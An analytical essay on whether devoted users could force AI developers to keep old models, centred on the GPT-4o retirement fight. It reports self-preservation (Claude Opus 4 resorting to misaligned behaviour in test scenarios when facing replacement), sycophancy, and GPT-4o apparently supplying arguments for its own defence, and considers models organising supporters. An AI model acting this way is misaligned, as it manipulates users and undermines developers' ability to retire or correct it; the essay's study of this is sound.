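# Could user devotion outweigh the controls on AI models by the end of the 2020s?

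## User devotion, the controls on AI models, and what outweighing them would mean

Companies that run AI chat services, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, replace the models behind them every few months. Some users grow attached to the old model, and a few go to real trouble or expense to keep it. They pay for a more expensive plan, cancel in protest, campaign online or try to rebuild the model elsewhere. User devotion means attachment this strong to a model or to the character it presents. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought back under pressure from users, and removed again in February 2026. OpenAI made each of these decisions, and devoted users would need far more leverage than they had then to make such decisions themselves. Where they could get that leverage depends on how these services work.

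### Models, weights and personas

A model of this kind is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model to produce answers, which engineers call inference. Everyone else has to send messages to someone who can run it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two such models from August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

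People use a closed model either by typing into a chat window or through software that calls the model through the API, a paid interface for programs. In the chat window, most people get the default model, which the company supplies unless the user picks another. Since October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the default has been GPT-6 Sol on the main paid plans and GPT-6 Luna on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. A legacy model is one that the company still serves, or that users still want, after a successor has become the default.

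A model's name doesn't reliably identify its weights. The GPT-4o that people talked to in ChatGPT changed over time, and OpenAI offered the later version to programmers under a separate label. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, noted that OpenAI withdrew that label in February 2026 and had issued no fixed copy of the later version. The newest GPT-4o left on the API dated from November 2024, so a user who went there to find an old companion would have found an earlier version of the model.

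The persona is the character that a model presents, including its tone, warmth, turns of phrase and sometimes a name. Training shapes it, and so does the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing those instructions, so a persona can change while the weights stay the same. A company can also try to keep one persona across several models. In August 2026 OpenAI said it aimed to do this with GPT-5.6 Sol, so that a user who asked for more thinking time would not feel that a different model had taken over. This matters for devotion because a good enough imitation might satisfy a user who loves the persona but would not satisfy one who loves the particular model.

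Retirement is the end of access to a model, and deprecation is the advance announcement of it. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a deprecated model still works but has a retirement date, and requests to a retired one fail. OpenAI calls the last stage "shutdown" on its API. A company can keep a retired model's weights. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A model can also be retired from one service before another. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but set 14 January 2027 as the last day for the model's remaining API versions.

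### How a company changes the model without asking

The user doesn't have a copy of the model, so the company can change it without the user's consent. The chat window sends text to the company's servers, and the company chooses what runs there.

Replacement is the plainest case. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations kept their history but continued automatically on newer models. ChatGPT users had about two weeks' notice for GPT-4o, and later 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. API customers generally get longer. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, and OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. Even so, OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last GPT-4o versions on the API, without stating a reason on its deprecations page. These notice periods are policies that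 the companies set themselves and can depart from.

A company can also change a model without renaming it. OpenAI's update to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 changed the style of its replies and removed canvas, a built-in editor for text and code.

Rerouting is harder to see. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, consisted of several models and a router, software that picks a model for each request. Fortune (2025) reported that many users took it for a single model. The following month, OpenAI began testing a router for safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system might switch models for individual messages on sensitive and emotional topics, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users got no notice of the switch. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore confide in it and get a reply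 from a different model.

Anthropic's later practice is more open. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automatic checks flag certain requests, for example in offensive cybersecurity, and a less capable model then answers under a visible label. Users can turn the switching off, but the conversation then pauses and they still don't get an answer from the original model.

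### The three controls

The first control is the developer's own. The developer holds the weights, shapes the model's character through training, controls the routing, and decides whether to release the weights. This control doesn't depend on money, and users can't run a model without its weights, however many of them sign a petition.

Cost is the second control. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves, and that it retires old ones to make room for new ones. OpenAI gave similar reasons for retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT, saying that they had limited usage and that retiring them would help it serve newer models better. In an email to developers, reproduced in a forum post titled *Deprecation notice*, it also mentioned reliability and simpler model selection. Neither company gives figures to support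 its account, and one that wanted to retire a model for legal reasons would have a strong motive to cite capacity instead. Still, the explanation is plausible because the supply of chips is finite.

The third control is commercial pressure from business customers, investors and concern for reputation. A developer that earns plenty from firms that want working software can afford to disappoint people who want a particular companion. Investors who have paid for growth will ask why scarce chips are serving last year's model. Business customers also have formal protections. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement obliged the company to notify a business customer when an update materially reduced what the service could do. OpenAI also tells developers that they may in some cases arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, an option for customers with enough money.

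A company's concern for its reputation can work for users as well as against them. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden limit on its use for AI research. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and by the next day the company had dropped the policy of hiding the limit (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week before the release, though nothing in the reporting ties the policy change to the filing. The critics' success is evidence that pressure can work quickly, but not that devotion can, because their grievance was professional.

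### The developer's choice as an inequality

Suppose that a developer cares only about money and has to decide whether to serve an old model for another year. It keeps the model if

R + B > C + O + L

Each term measures the difference between keeping the model and retiring it.

R is the revenue that the developer would lose if it retired the model. This is much less than the revenue from everyone who uses the model, because many of them would stay. In a hypothetical case where 100,000 subscribers paying 20 dollars a month prefer the old model, R is 24 million dollars a year if all of them would cancel and 2.4 million if one in ten would. (Strictly, one should subtract what the developer would have spent on serving the people who leave.) When it announced the retirement of GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure helps in estimating R, but it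 doesn't include what those users paid or how many of them would leave.

B is the wider cost of a backlash: bad press, distracted staff, and lost trust among people who never used the old model. Wu bases the split between R and B on the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 described exit and voice as two responses to a declining organisation. Exit shows up in R and voice in B. The campaign for GPT-4o seems to have been mostly voice. Of the 57,419 posts whose content Wu could classify, 2.32% dealt mainly with alternatives or ways of moving elsewhere. People who cancel quietly don't post, so this figure doesn't measure how many left.

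C is the direct cost of serving the model, including hardware, electricity and the engineers who maintain it. O is what the same chips and staff would have earned on other work, beyond that direct cost. C can be low while O is high, because an old model that is cheap to run may occupy machines that a newer model could use at a much higher profit. L is the expected legal and safety cost, which is the chance of a lawsuit, fine or serious incident multiplied by the damage it would do.

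No developer publishes these terms, and perhaps none calculates them in this form. The inequality is still useful because it separates claims that people tend to confuse. "Users love this model" is a claim about R and B, and it can be true of a model that loses money.

A developer can also change these terms. In May 2026 OpenAI let paying users keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after it changed the default, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Such an overlap probably lowers B, though it adds a few months of C. A warmer successor lowers R because fewer people have a reason to leave.

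The developments that might favour devoted users by 2029 act on different terms:

| Condition | Effect on the developer's choice |
|---|---|
| Consumers provide most of the revenue | Raises R relative to the rest, and may lower O if business demand for the chips is weak |
| Companion-first companies, which earn most of their money from users' relationships with AI characters | Raises R sharply for those companies, since attachment is what they sell |
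| Cheaper upkeep of old models | Lowers C, and lowers O if the old models can run on chips that nobody needs for new ones |
| Organised users | Raises B, and raises R if members cancel together |
| Models that organise their own supporters | Raises B and R through the users, but also raises L, because the developer would have a safety problem |
| Law | Moves L in either direction; a penalty for retiring a model would count on the left, with B |
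| Open weights | Takes the choice away |

Open weights differ in kind from the other conditions because a developer that has published a model's weights can stop serving the model but cannot recall the copies. Every other company that hosts the model then decides whether to keep serving it based on its own revenue and costs, and on whether it has a flagship product that needs the same machines. A hobbyist with the right hardware can run the model without any revenue. Developers still decide whether to publish weights in the first place, and they have chosen not to for most of the models that people have fought over.

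### What would count as outweighing the controls

Devoted users could succeed to three degrees. A concession is a temporary gain, such as a delay or a short restoration like the return of GPT-4o in August 2025. A constraint is a lasting change in how the developer keeps or shapes a model, which it would not have made without devoted users. For example, it might serve an old model for years, on chips it wants for something else, because too many subscribers would otherwise leave. Loss of control is the extreme outcome, in which devoted users keep a model running or unchanged against its developer's will, for example with stolen weights. Running an open-weight model with the developer's approval would not count.

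User devotion outweighs the controls when it produces a constraint or a loss of control over a leading developer's model. A leading developer is a company whose best models are among the strongest of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in 2026. Devotion that only keeps a small AI companion company from ever retiring a character would not be enough.

OpenAI's response to GPT-4o's users is a borderline case, but it is better described as a concession than as a constraint on how the company builds its models. OpenAI says that feedback from these users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with more warmth and more ways to adjust the tone. But it also gave those improvements as a reason why it could now retire GPT-4o, so the users got a substitute on the company's terms and lost what they had asked for.

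A developer may also accommodate devoted users by choice rather than under pressure. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service, and by request on the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the model's unusual character, its interest for research, the affection of people inside and outside the firm, and the company's wish to act on preferences the model had expressed in an interview. Anthropic made no such promise for other models. Some of these reasons are not in the inequality, so a developer that holds them may keep a model even when R + B falls short. A decision counts as accommodation if the developer would have made it even had devoted users neither threatened to leave nor made trouble. The best evidence of pressure is usually that a company announced a retirement, users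 protested, and the company then reversed its decision. A company's own description is weaker evidence, since a firm that has given way would often rather call it generosity. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it gave way over Opus 3, so the case counts as accommodation.

The forecast date is 31 December 2029. A constraint or a loss of control must have come about by then to count. Judgements of likelihood use five terms with fixed ranges, except where a named forecaster supplies other words or numbers:

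| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 5% |
| Unlikely | 5% to 30% |
| About as likely as not | 30% to 70% |
| Likely | 70% to 95% |
| Very likely | above 95% |

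## What happened when users fought the retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT for both free users and subscribers. By Wu's count, it remained the default for 451 days, longer than any other model except ChatGPT's first. Users who joined in that period and never switched models knew ChatGPT mainly as GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering.

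### The removal and return in August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, o3 and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Willison noted at the time that programs could still call GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI was therefore still running the model and could quickly put it back in the ChatGPT menu.

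Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some users had lost a working routine or suspected that OpenAI was sending their questions to cheaper models, while others had lost a confidant. In one post, which drew 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

OpenAI reversed its decision within days, though accounts differ on how many. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours and attributes it to requests from paying customers. Platformer dates the announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to Sunday 10 August. Altman also conceded that it had been a mistake to remove models people depended on for their work without warning them. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI promised substantial notice before any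 future removal.

The concession was limited. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), and GPT-5 remained the default for everyone. Devotion to GPT-4o does not fully explain the concession, because OpenAI also brought back o3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini after complaints, and Altman's apology was about workflows.

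### Rerouting and the second retirement

The concession soon lost some of its value. OpenAI announced its safety router on 2 September, and Turley confirmed on 27 September that it was switching some conversations to other models. Subscribers could still select GPT-4o but could no longer count on getting it in the conversations where many of them most wanted it. OpenAI tightened its control, and devoted users gained nothing from this episode.

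In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and that he hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat reported that he later apologised for the wording but stood by the argument. OpenAI said officially that month that it had announced no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o on 13 February. Sources disagree on whether 15 days' notice kept the promise made in August. The Hans India's *OpenAI to Phase Out GPT-4o and Older Models from ChatGPT* (2026) treated it as the advance warning that Altman had offered. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued three days before the removal, accused OpenAI of failing to give the "plenty of notice" it had promised. Platformer had argued in August that people deserved at least several months' notice.

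According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer configures for a particular job. Individual subscribers won no concession despite petitions and vigils, and lost the model earlier, on the announced day, 641 days after its launch.

### The end of GPT-4o on the API

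Developers could call four versions of GPT-4o. Three were snapshots that OpenAI had fixed on given dates. The fourth, chatgpt-4o-latest, was the later version that people knew from ChatGPT.

| GPT-4o text version | Notice | Shutdown | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| Snapshot of May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
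| Snapshots of August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

Protests changed none of these dates. In a forum post titled *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a developer asked OpenAI to keep chatgpt-4o-latest as a legacy option and said the suggested replacements refused more requests and used a narrower vocabulary. OpenAI shut the model down on schedule. When the company announced the end of the May 2024 snapshot along with many other models, one developer in the *Deprecation notice* thread threatened to move to Mistral or to Chinese models. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that the October shutdown went ahead.

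The last notice gave the August and November 2024 snapshots three months, which is OpenAI's minimum for specialised variants such as chat versions. These snapshots were ordinary models, so the six-month minimum should have covered them. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out the discrepancy within a week.

The six-month rule was on OpenAI's *Deprecations* page by 3 June 2026, more than four months before the notice, though the page gave no starting date. The notices OpenAI sent in April gave most ordinary models six months and most previews and specialised variants three, so it was probably already following the rule then.

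Unless it had an undisclosed safety or compliance reason, OpenAI broke its own six-month minimum. It gave no reason for the short notice on its deprecations page or in its *Changelog*, which lists other deprecations from June and August but not this one. The same notice also covered GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which makes a problem specific to GPT-4o less likely. OpenAI had not abandoned the six-month period in general, since two weeks earlier it had given developers that long to leave GPT-5.1. It had also shown that it could change the rule when it wanted to. Between August and November, it moved image models into the three-month class and left ordinary text models where they were.

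Hardly anyone fought it. A thread about the missing notice, started on the OpenAI Developer Forum on 30 October, had 200 views and no replies by mid-November. One likely reason is that OpenAI had removed the version people loved in ChatGPT from the API in February, so devoted users had less to save. Developers could also save money by switching. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text OpenAI bills for), compared with $2.50 for GPT-4o in November 2025.

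### What the 0.1% figure measures

OpenAI defended the February retirement of GPT-4o by saying that 0.1% of users were "still choosing" it each day. Fortune (2026) calculated that this was about 100,000 people, using an estimate of 100 million daily users. But OpenAI didn't say which users it had counted. If it meant weekly users, 0.1% would be 700,000 people, based on the 700 million ChatGPT had in August 2025.

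The 0.1% figure is a share of all users, most of whom couldn't choose GPT-4o because free users had lost it in August and never got it back. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in twenty had a plan that included GPT-4o. Then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select it, which is still a small minority, but one made up entirely of people on paid plans.

Routing complicates the figure further. People who wanted GPT-4o for emotional conversations had less reason to select it once OpenAI could hand those conversations to another model. An unknown number may have given up on it or left ChatGPT before January, though the effect may be modest. The word "choosing" suggests that OpenAI counted selections, so someone who picked GPT-4o but got a reply from GPT-5 would still be counted. A daily count also misses people who used the model only once or twice a week, but it includes people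 who selected it from habit and would hardly have noticed its absence.

The figure is poor evidence of how many people preferred GPT-4o. It is better evidence for OpenAI's decision, because the users who could select the model were the ones whose subscription revenue was at risk. It doesn't show that users had simply drifted away. GPT-4o was the default until the day it was first removed. OpenAI then changed the default, limited the old model to paying users and began routing some of its conversations to other models. Each of those steps would reduce use even if nobody's preferences had changed. Separating preference from access would require GPT-4o's share among paying users in both the autumn and January, and OpenAI gave neither in its notice.

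### Why OpenAI gave way in August and not in February

Falling use fits the dates well, even if OpenAI caused much of the fall. When the company took GPT-4o away from everyone who used the default in August, it couldn't know how many of them would mind. By January it had months of data on who would pay for the model and take the trouble to select it. On the same day, OpenAI also retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, which had no comparable following or controversy. This suggests that it was removing models that few people used.

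The January figure of 0.1% deserves limited weight, because OpenAI may have planned GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT well before publishing it. In November, the company had announced that chatgpt-4o-latest would leave the API on 17 February, four days after what turned out to be GPT-4o's last day in ChatGPT. Use could also have been low in November, but in that case the published figure justified the decision more than it prompted it.

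OpenAI also released successors tuned for warmth between the two protests. In August the only substitute was GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as an improvement on GPT-4o partly because it encouraged less emotional reliance. By February there were GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with a "Friendly" style and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. These didn't win over the most devoted GPT-4o users. Fortune reported that they complained GPT-5.2 wasn't on the same wavelength, in part because of guardrails meant to discourage the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. The Decoder doubted that tone settings would be enough for them. But OpenAI only needed to satisfy the less attached users, who had found GPT-5 cold and might otherwise have joined a second revolt.

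The longer notice explains less. It removed the grievance that Altman had conceded, the suddenness of the change, and so made it harder for protesters to recruit people who cared only about their workflows. It also gave opponents two weeks to organise, which they used. If surprise had been the main cause of the August reversal, two weeks' warning might have been enough to prevent another. But in August people also asked for the model itself, and OpenAI gave it back for six months, far longer than was needed to make up for the lack of warning.

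The role of legal risk is harder to judge. Families began suing OpenAI over GPT-4o's conversations in late August 2025, after the restoration, and the growing legal pressure could have pushed the company towards retiring the model. OpenAI would have good reason not to mention this. But it kept offering GPT-4o to subscribers for more than five months after the first suit, to some organisations for another seven weeks, and to developers for most of a year beyond that. A company that regarded the model as an urgent liability would probably have moved faster. Routing sensitive chats elsewhere was also a way to reduce the risk without retiring the model.

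Low use and acceptable substitutes are the best-supported explanations for the different outcomes. Advance notice helped a little, and legal risk may have contributed. We can't separate these four causes by comparing only two decisions, because all four changed in the same direction. Still, August now looks unusually favourable for the protesters. OpenAI had taken the model from its whole user base at once, with nothing similar to offer, while still serving it to developers. Reversing the decision cost little and calmed many users who were annoyed but not devoted. In February, the devoted users protested largely without them.

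### Influence through the successors

The users who fought to keep GPT-4o failed, but they may still have influenced the models that replaced it. OpenAI says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The timing makes this possible, since the API snapshot of GPT-5.1 is dated 13 November 2025, three months after the protest, which is long enough to adjust a model's manner. But the claim was also convenient for OpenAI, which was about to retire GPT-4o, and a warmer ChatGPT might have pleased many people who had never asked for the old model. It is therefore uncertain how much of the change the devoted users caused.

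OpenAI acted on only some of the users' complaints, and users had no say in where it drew the line between friendliness and emotional dependence. It made the tone friendlier but also strengthened the safeguards against dependence, so users got back part of GPT-4o's manner without the kind of relationship that some of them had built on it.

The gain was also short-lived in its original form. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after it removed GPT-4o, and by then GPT-5.1 had its own admirers. In a forum post titled *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, one of them asked that future models keep its core behaviour and add new abilities to it, and objected to OpenAI's habit of turning upgrades into replacements. OpenAI shut down the chat version of GPT-5.1 on the API in July.

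OpenAI put some of what users asked for into the next model, then replaced that model on its own schedule. The users' influence would amount to more than a concession only if OpenAI kept a trait in model after model that it would otherwise have dropped, because it feared losing the users who loved that trait, and the record since GPT-4o doesn't show this.

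## Three forecasts about who will decide a model's fate

OpenAI got its way over GPT-4o, but one contest is weak evidence about the next three years. One forecast is that the controls will hold and developers will go on retiring models when it suits them. A second is that the controls will weaken until devoted users can force a developer to keep a model. A third is that developers will choose to keep old models because they come to believe they owe something to users or even to the models. The people named below mostly defend a single argument rather than a whole forecast.

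### The controls hold

Most people who use a model have no reason to campaign to keep it. They want a summary or working code, and will switch to a better model at a lower price. According to VentureBeat's price comparison, in November 2025 GPT-5.1 cost developers half as much as GPT-4o for input text and the same for output. Staying with GPT-4o therefore meant paying more for a less capable model, unless rewriting the software would have cost more than switching saved. Each such improvement draws away users who had stayed out of habit, until only devoted users are left to campaign for the older model.

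Fast replacement may also keep each group of devotees small. GPT-4o had well over a year as the default to gather admirers, whereas GPT-5.1 spent only about four months in ChatGPT. Wu cites a study by Skjuve and colleagues that followed 25 chatbot users for 12 weeks and found that their relationships with the chatbot generally grew gradually. If developers replace models every few months, devotion may split among many of them, and someone who misses GPT-5.1 wants something different from someone who misses GPT-4o. But GPT-5.1 did have admirers when OpenAI retired it, so fast replacement probably makes the groups smaller without preventing them from forming. It may also lead people to become attached to a persona that survives a change of model, which would suit the developer.

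Wu sorted the reasons given in 22,879 #keep4o posts, counting up to two per post. Trust or the continuity of a relationship appeared in 37% of the posts, and GPT-4o's manner or the quality of its replies in 31%. A company can copy the manner in a new model and carry over a user's chat history. But 28% of the posts complained that no alternative was equivalent, and 29% appealed to users' rights. Imitation can't resolve an appeal to rights, because the complaint is about who decides the model's fate. These figures come from people who were still campaigning, at about ten posts per author, so they describe the users whom OpenAI's substitutes had failed to win over. They don't show how many others the substitutes satisfied.

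Companies may be limited in how well they can imitate GPT-4o safely. The essay *AI Craziness* quotes a working hypothesis about the model's appeal from a commentator who posts as snav. In snav's account, large models form a picture of the user, and GPT-4o revealed its picture more readily than most, with great confidence and in flattering terms, as part of a shared role-play. GPT-5 kept the confidence for ordinary tasks but had strict limits on the role-play. *AI Craziness* concludes that a safe equivalent is possible but extremely difficult to make, because people wanted GPT-4o for the same traits that made it unsafe. If that is right, successors will keep losing the most devoted users, as GPT-5.2 did, and the forecast requires only that there be few of them.

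The OpenAI employee known as roon had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning roughly that its training had not made it behave as a safe and well-intentioned system should. In VentureBeat's paraphrase, he saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence of this fault, because the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it shaped their behaviour and led them to resist its retirement.

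This could happen without the model intending it. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on people's ratings of its answers, which favored answers that pleased them. Pleased users came back more often, and the more they used the model, the more likely they were to defend it. VentureBeat calls this a loyalty loop. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critique that its author admits to writing in an afternoon, traces GPT-4o's sycophancy, its habit of flattering and agreeing with users, to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on OpenAI's website.

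The account of the training is plausible, but the campaign is weaker evidence for it than roon supposed. A campaign is good evidence of manipulation only if people would seldom campaign for a model that did not manipulate them. Suppose that manipulative models attract campaigns twice as often as merely likeable ones. A campaign would then double the odds that the model is manipulative, raising a probability of 20% to 33%. In August 2025 people also complained about losing o3 and GPT-4.1, which had no reputation for manipulation, so the true ratio may be modest. The update that OpenAI had to withdraw in April 2025 is better evidence of sycophancy, and it does not depend on whether anyone campaigned.

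The campaigners' posts are more informative than the fact that they campaigned. According to *AI Craziness*, some campaigners repeatedly posted GPT-4o's output word for word, which suggests that the model was supplying the arguments for its own defence. The essay also says that most people who wanted continued access were nowhere near this extreme. It quotes one defender, posting as Kore, who objected that calling users "zombies" under "mind control" was dehumanising and gave critics an excuse to ignore them.

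Roon described many messages from severely depressed people who said that talking to a chatbot, almost always GPT-4o, was keeping them from getting even worse. He thought this was probably good unless it replaced something better in the long run, which he admitted nobody could judge from afar. So he could believe both that the model was unsafe and that it was helping some of the people who wanted it.

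If developers accept roon's argument, protest may work against the protesters. A developer normally treats a loud campaign as a reason to keep a model. One that sees the campaign as a symptom of manipulation will also see greater legal and safety risks in keeping the model, and the louder the campaign, the more it will want to retire it. Users who describe how much they depend on GPT-4o would then strengthen the case for removing it.

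### The controls weaken

Devoted users could constrain OpenAI even if it kept every copy of a model's weights, because they could still stop being customers. The constraint would hold if retiring the model would cost the company more than serving it. Only a loss of control would require users to break the company's hold on the weights.

The usual reason for thinking that a devoted minority could win comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that small groups often defeat much larger ones because of the way people share the benefits of success. If a group wins a tax cut or a better law, its members benefit whether or not they helped. In a large group, one person's effort makes no noticeable difference, so self-interested members leave the work to others. In a group with only a few members, one of them may gain enough to make acting alone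 worthwhile. Olson's example was an industry with a handful of firms that obtains a tariff or a tax loophole even though most of the population loses by it.

An old model can look like a case of this kind. Suppose 100,000 devoted users would each value another year of it at 500 dollars, and keeping it costs 20 million dollars, which the developer spreads over 50 million subscribers. Retiring the model would deprive the devoted users of 50 million dollars in value and save every other subscriber 40 cents, which is too little for anyone to organise over.

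But 100,000 strangers are a large group in Olson's sense, however small a share of ChatGPT's users they may be. A self-interested member will join the campaign only if

p × v > c

Here v is what another year of the model is worth to that person, p is how much one person's effort raises the chance of success, and c is the cost of the effort. If v is 500 dollars and p is one in 100,000, the expected gain is half a cent. Someone who gives up evenings worth 50 dollars would have to value another year of the model at more than 5 million dollars for the expected gain to exceed the cost.

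The example also has the wrong opponent. Devoted users have to overcome the developer, not the subscribers who would save 40 cents, and the developer is already organised, with one decision-maker and a paid staff. The subscribers matter indirectly, because the developer has less reason to resist the more of the cost it can pass on to people who won't notice it.

Devotion can still bring people into a campaign that Olson's self-interested member would avoid. Olson allowed in a footnote that members of a large group might rationally work for a utopia, because a tiny increase in the chance of an enormous benefit can be worth the effort. Some users describe GPT-4o as a benefit close to that size. Olson also conceded that his theory was not very useful for explaining committed people who work for lost causes, though he thought such groups insignificant.

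Campaigning may also be rewarding in itself. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman had emphasised the time, effort and perhaps money that customers spend on voice, his term for trying to influence a firm. He later decided that he had underrated voice, partly because spending that time and effort can become a benefit. Someone who has lost a companion may value the company of others who understand the loss, and so take part even with little hope of success. Similarly, Olson found that successful large lobbies were by-products of organisations that gave their members private rewards, such as insurance or a social life, which he called selective incentives. A users' group could keep its members in the same way by offering friendship or practical help.

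Large numbers help too. Oliver's *Paradox of Group Size* challenged the belief that collective action is harder for larger groups, because larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. A demonstration needs some minimum number of willing students, and a larger university is more likely to have them. Wu's collection of #keep4o posts came from 6,270 accounts, or roughly one for every 110,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in August 2025. Posts appeared on 241 of the 243 days that Wu studied. A tiny fraction of such a large user base can therefore sustain a lasting movement. The persistence of #keep4o is evidence against the idea that devoted users always give up, but it didn't give them enough leverage to save the model.

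Users might get more leverage by leaving, which doesn't require anyone to make a sacrifice for the group. Olson described the National Farmers Organization, which asked American farmers to withhold their produce until prices rose. Its strikes failed, as his theory predicted, because each farmer did better by selling while others held out. By contrast, a subscriber who cancels ChatGPT after losing a favourite model saves 20 dollars a month, and isn't tempted to resubscribe if that model was the main reason for subscribing.

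Hirschman's idea of loyalty helps explain when the threat of leaving would be strongest. He thought customers generally gave up nothing by leaving unless they felt loyal. A loyal customer is therefore slower to leave and has more reason to complain. But devoted users are loyal to a model, and to the company only because it supplies the model. They are among the customers least likely to leave while the model is available, but may be among the most likely once the company retires it. Their threat is strongest at retirement, so a developer that takes it seriously has to act beforehand. #keep4o (2026) tried to exploit this by threatening a "global cancellation strike" for the day of GPT-4o's removal. OpenAI removed the model anyway, presumably because it expected few people to cancel or could afford to lose them.

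Users may also have no real alternative. Wu points out that other models don't count as one if people can't take their established ways of working with them. Someone who believes that nothing equals GPT-4o may stay with ChatGPT as the second-best choice. Calling GPT-4o irreplaceable is therefore a good argument for keeping it, but it weakens a user's threat to leave. The threat would be more credible if another company offered a close match or if users could run the model elsewhere.

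The forecast relies on the three controls changing, and nothing in the nature of AI guarantees that any of them will persist. The developer's control over a model lasts while the company keeps the weights secret and nobody else offers a close enough substitute. Serving costs depend on the price and scarcity of chips, and commercial pressure depends on who pays.

These market conditions could also shift against devoted users. Business revenue could grow faster than consumer revenue, or new models could use every chip the industry can make. Cheaper computing may not help an old model much if it also makes the newest models more profitable to serve. It is much easier to show that a control could weaken than that it will by the end of 2029, and Olson and Hirschman don't help with the date.

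### Developers give way by choice

Anthropic has given four reasons to regret retiring models. Some users value a particular model's character even when a newer one is more capable. Researchers still have things to learn from old models. Models may behave dangerously if they expect to be replaced. They may also have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic considers the most speculative of the four reasons.

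There is some experimental evidence for this danger. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario offered none, it resorted to misaligned behaviour. Anthropic therefore wants to train models to respond more calmly to retirement, and to make retirement itself less alarming to them.

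In a trial interview before its retirement, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about being retired but asked Anthropic to give more support to users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic responded by piloting a support page with advice on moving to another model, though these users wanted to keep the one they had. Most of Anthropic's reasons support similarly limited measures. Preserving a model's weights keeps future research possible and may reduce any harm retirement does to the model, but it doesn't let users keep talking to it.

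GPT-4o's supporters make a stronger claim, that OpenAI owes them continued access. The #keep4o movement describes the model as an accessibility aid that neurodivergent and disabled people use to cope with work and other people. It also argues that OpenAI invited the attachment. The company launched GPT-4o with an affectionate voice demonstration, and Sam Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. By #keep4o's account, Altman said in an October 2025 livestream that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o, and answered "yes" when asked whether adults would get the older models back without rerouting. The movement says people renewed their subscriptions because of such assurances.

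The evidence for the medical part of this case is weak. #keep4o relies on a community-led survey of 604 people, in which 47% of those who used GPT-4o for accessibility said their therapists approved and none reported disapproval. It also compares the model's benefits with those of antidepressants. The survey can't support that comparison, because nobody assigned the respondents to use GPT-4o or go without it. People who loved the model were probably also more willing to answer than people it had harmed. The survey found that GPT-5.2 met these users' needs in 0% of cases, which is so extreme that it suggests the respondents had already made up their minds. The answers do show that some people sincerely experienced the retirement as the loss of a support, and roon's correspondents said much the same.

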